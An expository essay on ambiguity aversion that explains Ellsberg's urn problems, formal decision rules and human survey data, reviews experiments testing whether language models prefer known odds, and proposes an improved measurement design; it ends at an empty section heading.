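# Should AI systems inherit human ambiguity aversion?

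## What ambiguity aversion is and how it is measured

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for bets with known odds over bets with unknown odds, even when nothing suggests that the unknown odds are worse. The usual illustration has two urns: one holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in undisclosed proportions. Many people pick the first urn when offered a prize for drawing red, and pick it again when offered the same prize for drawing black.

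Economists have used ambiguity aversion to explain why people stay out of the stock market, buy insurance or turn down free genetic tests. The question now extends to AI systems, because they learn from human text and judgments, and people let them make choices when no one knows the odds. It is hard to discuss whether these systems should share the preference without knowing exactly what it is and how much of it people have.

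In this literature, risk means uncertainty with known probabilities, such as a draw from the 50–50 urn. Ambiguity means uncertainty with unknown probabilities, not unclear wording. The economist Frank Knight drew much the same distinction in 1921. By the 1950s, many theorists thought they could avoid it by inferring probabilities from people's bets. Someone who will stake one dollar to win two on an event, but refuses worse odds, is treating its probability as one third, whatever the evidence for that belief. If all of a person's bets are consistent in this way, every uncertainty can be treated as a risk.

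The statistician Leonard Savage built the standard theory on this idea in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage proved that anyone whose choices obey a short list of axioms chooses as if by a single rule, subjective expected utility. The rule assigns a probability p(s) to each possible state of the world s and a utility u to each outcome, and picks the option f with the highest average utility:

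V(f) = Σ p(s) · u(f(s))

The formula does not account for how well founded the probabilities are. A 50% from counting balls and a 50% from having no idea enter the sum in the same way. Savage conceded that people feel "sure" of some probabilities and "unsure" of others, and that the theory did not represent the difference.

### Ellsberg's two urns

Daniel Ellsberg (1961) challenged this feature in *Risk, Ambiguity and the Savage Axioms*, using the two urns and a prize of $100. He first asks whether you would rather bet on red or black in the unknown urn, and then asks the same about the known urn. Most respondents do not care. Next, he asks whether you would rather bet on red in the known urn or red in the unknown one, and repeats the question for black.

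Most respondents prefer the known urn both times. Let p be the probability that they assign to red in the unknown urn. Then:

- preferring the known urn for red means 1/2 > p;
- preferring the known urn for black means 1/2 > 1 − p, so p > 1/2.

No number satisfies both. Neither the size of the prize nor the person's taste for gambling matters, because every bet pays either 100 dollars or nothing. A suspicion that someone filled the urn unfairly can explain one of the two choices but not both, because an urn that is short of red balls has extra black ones.

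A smaller group, who are ambiguity seeking, prefer the unknown urn both times. They contradict themselves in the same way, with the inequalities reversed. Only someone who is indifferent between the urns, or who prefers the unknown urn for one colour and the known urn for the other, can be using a single probability.

The pattern persists when people have a little evidence about the unknown urn. Ellsberg reports that respondents who first see one red and one black ball drawn from it will pay somewhat more to bet on it, but still much less than they will pay to bet on the known urn. Knight had predicted otherwise, arguing that a man who knew nothing about the mix "would have to act on the supposition that the chances are equal".

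### Three colours and the sure-thing principle

Ellsberg's second problem uses one urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The table gives the dollar payoffs of four bets.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60 balls) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: on red | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| II: on black | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| III: on red or yellow | 100 | 0 | 100 |
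| IV: on black or yellow | 0 | 100 | 100 |

People choose between I and II, and then between III and IV. They usually choose I and IV. If b and y are the probabilities of black and yellow, choosing I implies that 1/3 > b. Choosing IV implies that b + y > 1/3 + y, and subtracting y from both sides gives b > 1/3, so again no value of b fits both choices.

This version directly tests one of Savage's axioms, the sure-thing principle: if two options pay the same in some state of the world, what they pay there should not affect the choice between them. Bets I and II both pay nothing on yellow, and bets III and IV both pay 100. If we ignore the yellow column, the two choices are identical, so anyone who prefers I to II should prefer III to IV. Savage argues that if you would not care which bet you held when you knew the ball was yellow, and would prefer the bet on red when you knew it was not, then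 you should also prefer the bet on red when you don't know.

People who choose I and IV can reply that adding a prize on yellow changes what they know about their chances. Bet I wins with a probability of exactly one third, but with the added prize the probability could be anything from one third to certainty. The bet on black wins with a probability somewhere between zero and two thirds, and the same addition makes it exactly two thirds. Bets I and IV are therefore the two with known odds. Theorists still argue over whether this is a good reason for choosing them or a mistake.

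Ellsberg argued that these people's choices depend on the quality of the information as well as on the payoffs and relative likelihoods. He called this quality ambiguity. It depends on how much information there is, of what type, how reliable it is and whether the sources agree, so plentiful information can still be ambiguous if the experts contradict each other. His examples from outside the urns include the results of research and development and the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent. Fear of the worst payoff would not explain the choices. Every bet in the table pays zero at worst and 100 at best, so a person who looked only at worst payoffs, or at some mixture of worst and best, would be indifferent among all four.

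### The difference from risk aversion

Ambiguity aversion is different from risk aversion, the ordinary caution people have about gambling. Suppose the least Ana would accept in exchange for a 100-dollar bet on the known urn is 40 dollars. The bet pays 50 on average, so she is risk averse. If her minimum for the same bet on the unknown urn is also 40, whichever colour she bets on, she is ambiguity neutral, because the unknown odds don't lower the bet's value to her. Ben's minimum is 50 dollars for the bet on the known urn, so he is risk neutral, but 40 for the bet on the unknown urn, again whichever colour he bets on, so he is ambiguity averse. Savage's theory can account for Ana's choices through the shape of her utility function, but it cannot account for Ben's.

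### Decision rules that allow for it

To model agents like Ben, theorists dropped the assumption that an agent has exactly one probability for each event. Instead, the agent has a set of priors, a collection C of probability distributions P that it regards as possible. *More Ambiguous or More Complex?* (Aydogan, Berger and Théroude, 2023) sets out the main rules side by side.

The best known is maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989. It values an option by its worst average utility over the set:

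V(f) = the minimum of E[u(f)] over all P in C

Alpha-maxmin also gives some weight to the best case. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sits on the worst:

V(f) = α · (minimum of E[u(f)] over C) + (1 − α) · (maximum of E[u(f)] over C)

With α = 1 this is maxmin again, and with α = 0 the agent considers only the most favourable distribution.

The smooth ambiguity rule, from Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji in 2005, keeps every distribution in play. The agent gives each a weight μ(P) for how plausible it is, computes the average utility under each, and passes those averages through a function φ before adding them up:

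V(f) = Σ μ(P) · φ(E[u(f)] under P)

If φ is a straight line, the rule reduces to subjective expected utility. If φ is concave, so that it flattens out as it rises, a bad distribution lowers an option's value more than an equally good one raises it, so the agent is ambiguity averse.

The rules can assign different values to the same bet. For example, a bet might pay 100 dollars if a ball drawn from the unknown urn is red, with utility equal to dollars so that risk aversion plays no part. An ambiguity-neutral agent whose best estimate of the chance of red is 50% values the bet at 50 dollars. If the agent considers any share of red between 30% and 70% possible, the bet is worth 30 dollars under maxmin. Under alpha-maxmin it is worth 30α + 70(1 − α) dollars, which is 40 dollars when α is 0.75 and 50 dollars when α is 0.5.

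For the smooth rule, suppose that the share of red is either 25% or 75%, with equal weight, and let φ be the square root. The two averages are 25 and 75 dollars, and their square roots are 5 and about 8.66, with a mean of about 6.83. Squaring that mean converts it back to about 46.7 dollars. This is a small discount from the overall average of 50 dollars, but the discount grows with the spread. If the share is either 5% or 95%, the same rule gives about 35.9 dollars.

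By symmetry, the bet on black has the same value as the bet on red, so the maxmin agent values each at 30 dollars, although holding both would pay 100 dollars for certain. No single probability of red could produce both values, just as none could produce the two-urn pattern. Maxmin also reproduces the three-colour answers. If black can have any probability from zero to two thirds, bets I, II, III and IV are worth about 33, 0, 33 and 67 dollars, so the agent prefers I to II and IV to III.

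Ellsberg proposed a less pessimistic rule than maxmin, a weighted average of the agent's best estimate and its worst case. With equal weights and a range from 30% to 70%, the bet on red is worth 40. He wrote in his abstract that people "act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely" than they believe they are.

A practical difference between the rules is whether they separate attitude from information. Maxmin combines both in the set. As Aydogan and colleagues point out, a narrower set may reflect better information, less aversion, or both. We therefore can't tell from a low bid for the unknown urn whether the bidder knows little or is very cautious. Alpha-maxmin and the smooth rule at least represent the two separately, with attitude in α or φ and information in C or μ.

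### Matching probabilities

Which urn someone prefers shows whether they avoid or seek ambiguity, but not how strongly. To measure the strength, researchers find the matching probability, which is the known chance of winning that a person finds exactly as good as the ambiguous bet. If someone is indifferent between the unknown urn and an urn with 40 red balls in 100, their matching probability is 40%. Their aversion is the ten-point gap between that and the neutral 50%. A matching probability above 50% indicates ambiguity seeking. In the worked example, the maxmin agent's matching probability is 30% and the smooth agent's is about 46.7%.

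Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating ambiguity preferences and perceptions in multiple prior models*, measured ambiguity aversion in a representative panel of Americans. Respondents chose between a box with 50 purple and 50 orange balls and a box with an unknown mix, or clicked "Indifferent". They could win $15 in real money if a purple ball was drawn from the box they chose. In the next round, the known box's chance of winning fell to 25% if they had chosen it, or rose to 75% if they had chosen the unknown box. Up to four rounds narrowed down the known chance of winning at which a respondent was indifferent between the boxes.

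The method is attractive because both boxes offer the same prize. Under alpha-maxmin, the utility of that prize multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels, so the researchers can measure attitudes to ambiguity without estimating risk aversion.

Purple was always the winning colour, so respondents may have suspected that the box held few purple balls. Dimmock and colleagues checked this with a further 500 people, half of whom could choose their own colour. Fewer than 1% of that half changed it, and the matching probabilities of the two halves did not differ significantly. Noise is a more serious problem. When the survey repeated the comparison with slightly altered odds, 42% of respondents contradicted an earlier choice at least once, so the averages are more trustworthy than any one person's score.

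### How common it is, and where it reverses

The table gives the shares that Dimmock and colleagues found among 2,991 respondents. The neutral chance is the probability that a person with no reason to favour any colour would assign. For the 10% and 90% questions, the boxes held balls of ten colours, and the respondent won on one colour in the first question and on nine in the second. The losses were hypothetical.

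| Question | Averse | Neutral | Seeking | Median matching probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain, neutral chance 10% | 18.5% | 21.5% | 60.0% | 17.5% |
| Gain, neutral chance 50% | 52.4% | 9.9% | 37.7% | 47% |
| Gain, neutral chance 90% | 57.7% | 12.8% | 29.5% | 77% |
| Loss, neutral chance 50% | 33.6% | 26.9% | 39.6% | 50% |

About half of Americans are ambiguity averse in Ellsberg's classic bet, and well over a third seek ambiguity. Results from other populations look broadly similar. The same paper cites 68% averse, 10% neutral and 22% seeking in a Dutch sample of 666; 52% averse among Italian bank customers; and 57% averse among a small group of Ethiopian farmers.

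Surprisingly, most people prefer the *unknown* box for an unlikely gain (top row). For losses, too, ambiguity seeking is slightly more common than aversion. Other experiments have also found ambiguity seeking. *Ambiguity attitudes* (Trautmann and van de Kuilen, 2015) reviews the experimental literature, and other researchers take from it a fourfold pattern in which people avoid ambiguity for gains of moderate or high likelihood and for unlikely losses, but seek it for unlikely gains and for losses of moderate likelihood. The review found only limited and mixed evidence on whether these laboratory measures predict what people do elsewhere.

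Part of the reversal needs no change of attitude. A box with balls of ten colours could hold up to 90 more winning balls than the expected ten, but at most ten fewer. The possible surprises are mostly pleasant. Dimmock and colleagues capture this with a set of priors that runs from (1 − δ)π to (1 − δ)π + δ, where π is the neutral chance and δ measures how little the person trusts it. Alpha-maxmin then gives the matching probability

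m = (1 − δ)π + (1 − α)δ

Their estimates for a representative American are α = 0.56 and δ = 0.40. With these values, the formula gives 23.6%, 47.6% and 71.6% for the three gain questions, close to the average answers of 24.1%, 48.2% and 71.0%. A constant and rather mild dislike of ambiguity is therefore enough to produce ambiguity seeking at one end of the scale and strong aversion at the other. The researchers had to allow a separate α for losses.

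How many people count as neutral depends heavily on the method. In *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception* (Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann, 2015), 501 laboratory participants bet on the colour of a chip drawn from a bag, and chose their winning colour before they knew what the task was. The first choice was the classic bet with no "indifferent" option, and 61% took the known bag, which looks like ordinary ambiguity aversion. When participants then compared the unknown bag with a list of known chances in steps of five percentage points, 63% switched where a neutral person would. Across the four treatments with pure gains or pure losses, the neutral share ranged from 63% to 78%, compared with about 10% to 27% in the American survey.

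The two studies disagree less than this suggests. The median matching probability in the classic bet was 47% in one and 48% in the other. The list lumps people with a faint aversion together with the truly indifferent, as Kocher and colleagues acknowledge, while the survey counts anyone who does not click "Indifferent" as averse or seeking. My-urn-or-yours questions of the simple kind will tend to make the preference look more widespread than it is strong. (By 2018, when the journal version came out, the title had softened to *Ambiguity aversion is not universal*.)

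The fourfold pattern did appear among the minority who clearly departed from neutrality. The share choosing the unknown bag was 15% for an even chance of a gain, 71% for a one-in-ten chance of a gain, 65% for an even chance of a loss and 28% for a one-in-ten chance of a loss. But these groups had only 17 to 26 people each, and in the full sample 63% chose the unknown bag for a one-in-ten chance of a loss, the opposite of what the pattern predicts. The evidence that people seek ambiguity for unlikely gains is much stronger than the evidence that they avoid it for unlikely losses.

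Recent work with a richer task also finds mild ambiguity aversion on average and large differences between people. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 154 subjects repeatedly divided a budget among three assets. One asset paid off with a known probability of one third, and the other two had unknown probabilities that summed to two thirds. The best-fitting α clustered just above one half, the neutral value. But an alpha-maxmin type of rule better explained the choices of 43% of the subjects, while a model in which people act on a single set of equal probabilities better explained those of 45%.

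## What language models do when the odds are unknown

People's choices in Ellsberg's bets vary, and the typical person gives up only two or three percentage points of probability to avoid the unknown urn. Language models' choices vary much less. When researchers offer them an even chance of a prize from a known urn or a bet on the same prize from an unknown one, most models take the known urn almost every time. It is unclear whether this is ambiguity aversion, because most of the experiments compare two bets of equal value, and an agent indifferent to ambiguity loses nothing by taking the known urn.

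The tested models are also old. GPT-4, which appears in two of the studies, dates from 2023, and the newest models in any of them date from 2025. Researchers often keep using models after most users have moved on. For example, *Mimicry without understanding*, an August 2026 study of decision bias, used GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, both released in 2024. AI has changed a great deal since the tested models were released, so the results below may not hold for current systems.

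### The two-urn question

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, ran the broadest comparison. They collected sixteen questions that psychologists had used to expose biases in people, and asked twelve models each question 100 times. Six questions concern preferences, such as attitudes to gambles and to waiting. The other ten concern beliefs and usually have a correct answer. The researchers chose a large advanced model, a smaller one of the same generation and an older one from each of four companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0.5.

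The urn question is Ellsberg's two-urn problem with a prize of 20 dollars. The model chose an urn for a bet on red, then one for a bet on black. Both questions came in a single message, so each message stands in for one participant. With each choice, the model had to give its confidence and a brief explanation, and say whether its reasoning was mainly intuitive or analytical. The known urn always came first, and the model had no option to say it was indifferent.

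The human-like answer is to choose the known urn for both colours. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B all gave this answer in 100 out of 100 runs. The table shows how often they gave the human-like answer to each preference question.

| Preference question | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gamble, framed as a gain and then as a loss | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
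| Even bet to win $110 or lose $100 | 0% | 66% | 88% | 0% |
| One-in-1,000 chance of winning, then of losing, $5,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Short trip to save $5 on a cheap or an expensive item | 81% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Known or unknown urn | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| $100, or $110 a day later, now and in a month | 0% | 100% | 100% | 93% |

No other question, among these six or the ten on beliefs, got the human-like answer from all four models every time.

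The table also shows that none of the four models simply picked the first option every time. The known urn always came first, so a model that did this would have scored 100%. To answer the question in the top row as they did, GPT-4, Claude and Gemini had to pick the second option in one of its two parts, and Llama had to pick it in both. The order could still have affected close choices.

Calling a unanimous result "human-like" is generous, because in most studies of people, between half and two thirds favour the known odds. A model that chooses the urn with known odds in all 100 runs gives the most common human answer but does not reproduce the variation in people's answers. The 100 runs are also closer to asking one respondent the same question 100 times than to asking 100 people.

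Bini and colleagues then compared the twelve models. The next table gives the estimated differences in percentage points, adjusted for differences between the companies.

| Comparison | Preference questions: rational | Preference questions: human-like | Belief questions: rational | Belief questions: human-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced rather than older model | −23 | +27 | +41 | −33 |
| Larger rather than smaller model | −33 | +22 (not significant) | +24 | −16 |

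Newer and larger models were better at questions with a right answer, and their preferences were more like people's. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six preference questions, Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 3 Opus to four. On the ten belief questions, Gemini 1.0 Pro was mostly right on two, Gemini 1.5 Flash on five and Gemini 1.5 Pro on all ten. The researchers suspect that training on human ratings partly explains the trend in preferences. That trend rests on only six questions, one of which is the urn question, and on models from 2022 to 2024, so it is weak evidence about models in 2026.

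The researchers also tested whether prompts could reduce the models' biases. Adding a sentence that told the model to act as "a rational investor" who uses the expected utility framework raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points across all twelve models and all six preference questions. A sentence that told the model to act as an ordinary retail investor lowered the share by 3.9 points. Both effects are small compared with the differences between models.

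It is not obvious that the rational-investor sentence should have changed anything for the urns, because an investor who maximizes expected utility and puts the chance of red in the unknown urn at one half could choose either urn.

### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, which might remove the preference. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sparks of Rationality* with small and medium-sized open models: Qwen3 from Alibaba, Llama 3.1 from Meta and Olmo3 from the Allen Institute for AI. They compared Qwen3 with its reasoning switched on and off, and a reasoning version of Olmo3 with an ordinary one.

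With known odds, the reasoning models behaved much like calculators. In one task, the researchers offered a choice between a sure sum of 10 to 100 dollars and a gamble whose average payoff was 5% to 15% higher or lower. With reasoning on, the smaller Qwen3 model switched sharply from the sure sum to the gamble once the gamble was worth more on average. It also took stated probabilities almost at face value and, unlike people, weighed losses about as heavily as equal gains. With reasoning off, average payoffs often had little effect on the models' choices.

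The same researchers then asked models to choose between two urns of 50 balls. The known urn held 25 red balls and 25 blue or black ones (the researchers' descriptions vary), while the colour ratio in the unknown urn was "unspecified". Both urns paid the same prize, such as 30 dollars, if the ball drawn was red. The researchers varied the prize and the wording, and shuffled the order of the urns. Most of the models took the known urn nearly every time, with or without reasoning. Tak and colleagues describe this as far stronger than typical human ambiguity aversion, and count it among the main ways in which reasoning models still depart from rational choice.

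The ordinary version of Olmo3 largely followed the order in which the options appeared instead of engaging with the question. Because that order was shuffled, it chose each urn about 50% of the time, as a neutral agent might, and so seemed to be an exception. If the known urn had always come first, as in Bini and colleagues' prompt, the same behavior would have looked like extreme aversion.

The researchers also tried to change the preference by inducing emotions. They cite a psychological study that found that sadness moves people towards ambiguity neutrality. To induce sadness in the models, they prompted them to pretend to be a sad person. They also tried internal steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the numbers that a model computes as it writes. They derived the pattern from the difference between how the model represents sad and neutral texts.

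The sad prompt made the smaller Qwen3 model take the known urn slightly more often, while steering made it do so less often, especially for large prizes. Steering also reduced the preference for the known urn in the reasoning version of Olmo3, but the larger Qwen3 model behaved erratically. So the preference is not fixed, and someone with an interest in the outcome might be able to shift it.

Stronger steering moved the smaller Qwen3 model's choices closer to an even split. This may be a move towards neutrality, as the researchers believe, but a model that has stopped responding to the details of the gambles also splits its choices evenly, as Olmo3 did. Very strong steering did make the Qwen3 model less responsive to average payoffs in the gambles with known odds. But Tak and colleagues report that its urn choices still depended on the size of the prize, which would not happen if it were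 choosing purely at random.

### Three colours, and the same bet in disguise

The Ellsberg paradox is famous, and training data that describes its two urns probably also describes which one people choose. One way to check for a memorised answer is to keep the structure of the problem and change the story.

In *A Manager and an AI Walk into a Bar*, Chen, Kirshner and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 18 human biases, including ambiguity aversion. Their standard version of the ambiguity test uses Ellsberg's three-colour urn, with the same four bets.

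In the second version, the model plays a fruit importer. Exactly one of mangosteen, durian and rambutan will become popular next season. Mangosteen has a one-third chance, and durian and rambutan share the other two thirds in an unknown split. The importer first chooses between mangosteen and durian, then between mangosteen with rambutan and durian with rambutan. The third version replaces the fruits with three possible government standards for electronics, covering energy efficiency, waste management and data security.

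The paired questions help separate ambiguity aversion from ordinary beliefs about the world. An importer who thinks that North Americans will never take to durian should buy mangosteen in the first question, and mangosteen with rambutan in the second. An ambiguity-averse importer should also buy mangosteen in the first question, but switch to durian with rambutan in the second, because that pair has a known chance of two thirds.

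GPT showed ambiguity aversion, according to the summary and abstract in Neuroscience News' *AI Thinks Like Us*. The models showed human biases in almost half of all the experiments, and their answers were fairly consistent between the standard and business versions of the tests. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on problems with a mathematical solution but showed stronger biases on problems of preference. Bini and colleagues found the same pattern in models from four companies.

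This makes it less likely that the models are simply recalling the urn story, since few textbooks use durian to explain Ellsberg's problem. However, the consistency was found across the 18 biases as a group, and it doesn't measure how strong the preference is in any one version.

### Choices between bets of equal value

Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, uses Ellsberg's urns but says explicitly that his study does not test ambiguity aversion. He had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose among gambles paying between 0 and 3 dollars, and measured how closely the choices followed Savage's rule.

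Helzner's *From Insurance to Urns* (2026) uses 30 gambles. Of these, 8 gave the number of balls of every colour, 12 gave limits such as "at least 15" black balls, and 10 gave the number for only one colour. He built 100 decision problems from them and presented each in three orders at five temperatures, for 1,500 choices per model. Each model also wrote an assessment of every gamble, and his analysis used these texts to represent the options.

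The analysis assumes that the probability of choosing option i depends on its average utility V:

P(i) = exp(s · V(i)) / Σ exp(s · V(j)), summing over all the options j

Here s is the sensitivity to average utility. (Helzner calls it α, but it is unrelated to the α of alpha-maxmin.) If s is zero, the model chooses at random, and if s is very large, it almost always takes the best option.

The formula for V needs a single probability for every event, even for the urns with unknown contents. Suppose a model turns down an ambiguous gamble worth $1.60 on its best estimate and takes a known one worth $1.50. The analysis can treat this as a lower estimate of the ambiguous gamble's chances or as a lapse that lowers s, but it can't represent a dislike of unknown odds. Helzner says a test of ambiguity aversion would need a way to represent that dislike, such as a set of priors or the attitude parameter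 in alpha-maxmin. His main analysis also pools the three groups of gambles. It measures whether temperature changes s, both for the gambles and for a second task, handling insurance claims. Helzner found a clear pattern in two of the four combinations of model and task.

The other three studies do compare known with unknown odds, but the bets are worth the same. In Bini and colleagues' urns, if the model puts the chance of red in the unknown urn at p = 1/2, each bet has the same average utility and Savage's rule permits either choice. As Helzner notes, choosing among tied options "lies beyond what the standard prescribes". A model could therefore follow Savage's rule everywhere and still break ties by choosing the option with the stated odds. It would score 100% on the urn question without ever lowering its average utility.

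Ellsberg's contradiction, 1/2 > p and p > 1/2, depends on strict preference. A forced choice shows only that the model rates the chosen bet at least as highly as the other. The conditions then become 1/2 ≥ p and p ≥ 1/2, and p = 1/2 satisfies both. The same is true of the three-colour problem, where a model that puts the chance of black at exactly one third is indifferent within each pair of bets and can choose either without contradiction.

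A tie-break would be a strained explanation for such uniform results in people, who tend to scatter their choices when they have no preference. It is more plausible for a language model, because sampling settings can turn a slight lean into near unanimity. At a temperature of 0.5, if a single word decides the answer, a lean of 90 to 10 becomes about 99 to 1. Tak and colleagues always took the most likely next word, so for any given prompt even a lean of 51 to 49 would come out as 100%. We can therefore infer the direction of a preference from a share of 100%, but very little about its strength.

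In the experiment, reasoning models reliably chose the more valuable option whenever there was one, and took the known urn when the values were equal. An agent that maximises expected value and breaks ties towards stated odds would do this, but so would an agent with strong ambiguity aversion, so we can't distinguish the two from this experiment.

Tak and colleagues' prompt paid only on red, so a model might have avoided the unknown urn because it assigned a low probability to red, rather than because of ambiguity aversion. Bini and colleagues addressed this problem by asking about both colours, but partly reintroduced it by instructing the model to treat each scenario "as completely separate from the other". A model that takes this literally might treat the second question as being about a new urn, and could then assign a low probability to the winning colour in each urn.

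Helzner recalls the philosopher Isaac Levi's view that someone facing Ellsberg's urns may instead have no complete ranking of the bets, meaning they neither prefer one bet nor find the two equally good. If they must choose, they will pick one anyway, and an observer will wrongly record that choice as a preference.

Adding an "Indifferent" option may solve less of this than expected, because models can use it oddly. Tak and colleagues offered that option in separate tests of whether models' preferences were consistent. Asked to choose between 100 dollars today and 105 tomorrow, the larger Qwen3 model went back and forth about interest rates and then answered "Indifferent". When the choice was between 20 and 30 dollars, it wrote that it should probably answer "Indifferent" because it could not actually receive money, but then answered that it preferred the 30 dollars. A model's "Indifferent"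 may therefore mean that the question seemed strange, rather than that the two options are equally good, which is what people usually mean by it.

### Putting a price on the known urn

A better test is to make the known urn worse and see whether the model still chooses it. If the known urn has 45 winning balls out of 100 and the prize is 20 dollars, a bet on it is worth 9 dollars on average. A bet on the unknown urn is worth 10 dollars to an agent that puts the chance of winning at one half. Choosing the known urn costs that agent a dollar on average, so a tie-break can't explain the choice.

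Economists often ask people directly to price a bet. *Words or Numbers?* (2025) describes experiments that use the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method. A participant states the lowest price at which they would sell a bet, and the experimenter draws a price at random. If the drawn price is at least as high as the stated one, the participant sells at the drawn price, and otherwise they keep the bet. Misstating the price can only hurt them, so they have a reason to be honest. People set lower prices for ambiguous urns than for risky ones. *An Anonymized Urn-Based Experimental Dataset on Decision-Making under Risk and Ambiguity* (2026) provides similar raw human data, with stakes that can stand in for willingness to pay. Researchers could use it as a benchmark for models.

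This method's incentive is hypothetical for a language model because nobody pays the model. A series of simple choices is probably safer than a stated price, since it does not depend on the model being good at naming prices.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Prospect Theory Fails for LLMs*, have already run a series like this, with words in place of urns. They offered models a choice between two options with the same prize, one with a numerical chance of winning and the other with a chance described only by a word, such as "likely" or "uncertain". They varied the numerical chance and recorded where a model switched from one option to the other. This switching point is a matching probability for the word. They tested seven models, including gpt-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025.

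The table gives the switching points for three of the fourteen expressions. The first row shows the probabilities that people usually attach to the same words. The last column is the sum of the switching points for "likely" and "unlikely".

| | "likely" | "uncertain" | "unlikely" | "likely" plus "unlikely" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's usual reading | 80% | 50% | 25% | 105% |
| Mistral-7B | 57.5% | 48.1% | 38.3% | 95.8% |
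| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.8% | 35.5% | 33.5% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 65.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% | 68.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 42.4% | 29.0% | 19.1% | 61.5% |
| gpt-5-mini | 50.1% | 4.2% | 2.9% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.7% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 48.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.8% | 35.6% | 19.9% | 24.7% |

These discounts are large. gpt-5-mini prefers a known 5% chance to an "uncertain" one, and a known 51% chance to a "likely" one. If an event is likely, its opposite is unlikely, so an agent that assigns a single probability to each event should have roughly 100% in the last column. Most of the models have far less, as we would expect from ambiguity aversion.

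There are several reasons to be cautious about this result. The two words described separate bets, and the models were not told that the events were opposites. A model may have read "uncertain" as "improbable", which would explain its low switching point without any dislike of vagueness. Wang and colleagues also told gpt-5-mini and Gemini not to calculate expected values, which ruled out the most obvious way to reach a neutral answer. And Qwen2.5-7B valued "uncertain" far above "likely", so at least some of the numbers reflect confusion. Still, this is the only one of these experiments in which the models gave up a better chance to avoid a vague one, which suggests that they do not use vagueness only to break ties.

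### A better test

A stronger test would combine this stepwise method with Ellsberg's urns. The unknown urn holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. The known urn also holds 100 balls, and the researcher lowers the number of winning balls in steps, starting from 50. At each step, the model chooses between the urns many times, and the researcher records how often it takes the known one. The matching probability is the known urn's chance of winning at the point where this share crosses one half. If the model takes the known urn in 70 of 100 runs when that urn has 45 winning balls, and in 30 of 100 when it has 43, the matching probability is about 44%.

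The steps should be small near 50, because a test that jumps from 50 to 45 would miss ambiguity aversion of typical human strength. The test should also include steps above 50, because some models may seek ambiguity.

The researcher then repeats the series with black as the winning colour. If the two matching probabilities are m(red) and m(black), the measure of aversion is

A = 100% − m(red) − m(black)

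An agent with a single probability p for red has matching probabilities of p and 1 − p, so A is zero whatever it believes about the urn. A positive A means the agent discounts both colours, and a negative A means it seeks ambiguity. The table shows how four kinds of agent would behave.

| Agent | Known urn at 50%: red, black | Known urn at 45%: red, black | Matching probabilities: red, black | A |
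|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, breaks ties towards stated odds | takes it, takes it | refuses, refuses | 50%, 50% | 0 |
| Thinks that only 40% of the balls are red | takes it, refuses | takes it, refuses | 40%, 60% | 0 |
| Ambiguity averse | takes it, takes it | takes it, takes it | 40%, 40% | 20 points |
| Picks whichever option comes first | half the time | half the time | none | undefined |

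The first and third agents look the same in the existing experiments, and a test that pays only on red can't distinguish either of them from the second. The fourth agent shows why the order needs shuffling. Its choices stay at about one half however bad the known urn becomes, so it has no clear switching point. The labels also need shuffling, in case a model favors "Option A".

It would be sensible to ask about each colour in a new conversation, since a model that can see its first answer may just repeat it. But a suspicious model might then assume each time that whoever filled the urn left out the winning colour, which would make A positive even without aversion. To prevent this, the model could choose its own winning colour before it learns what the alternatives are, a method Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann used with people. An agent with a single probability would choose the colour it thinks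 more likely, or either if they are equal, so its matching probability would be at least 50%, and a lower figure would indicate aversion.

The story also needs to be disguised. Chen and colleagues' fruits and product standards are good templates, but what a model has learned about real products can affect its answers. Invented names avoid this problem. *Mimicry without understanding* used two made-up currencies, Tanas and Tenits, that no model could have read about. A disguised version of the urn problem might describe a warehouse with two kinds of made-up component, where a clerk has counted the stock in one room but not in the other. If A is large for urns and close to zero for components, the model has probably learned a fact about a famous experiment. If A is similar for both, the preference is more general.

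Repeating an identical prompt adds little information, and none when the model always takes its most likely next word. Varying the wording and story would be better. With 100 independent answers at a step, the margin of error on a share near one half is about ten percentage points, which is precise enough to locate where the share crosses one half if it falls steeply. Refusals need recording too, since GPT-4o chose neither option in 3.5% of cases in one part of the made-up-currency study.

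Finally, the test should include unlikely gains. None of the urn experiments on models included a one-in-ten chance, where most people prefer the unknown odds. With urns of ten colours, a researcher could measure matching probabilities at neutral chances of 10%, 50% and 90%, as Dimmock and Kouwenberg's survey did. In their formula, the matching probability m rises by 0.8(1 − δ) between the 10% and 90% questions. The researcher could solve this for the perceived ambiguity δ, then use the level of m to find the attitude α.

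A model that fully matched human attitudes to ambiguity would choose the unknown urn when the known urn offers a one-in-ten chance of winning. If it chose the known urn in that case too, it would prefer stated odds in general, which most people do not.

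## The case for an AI that is neutral about unknown odds

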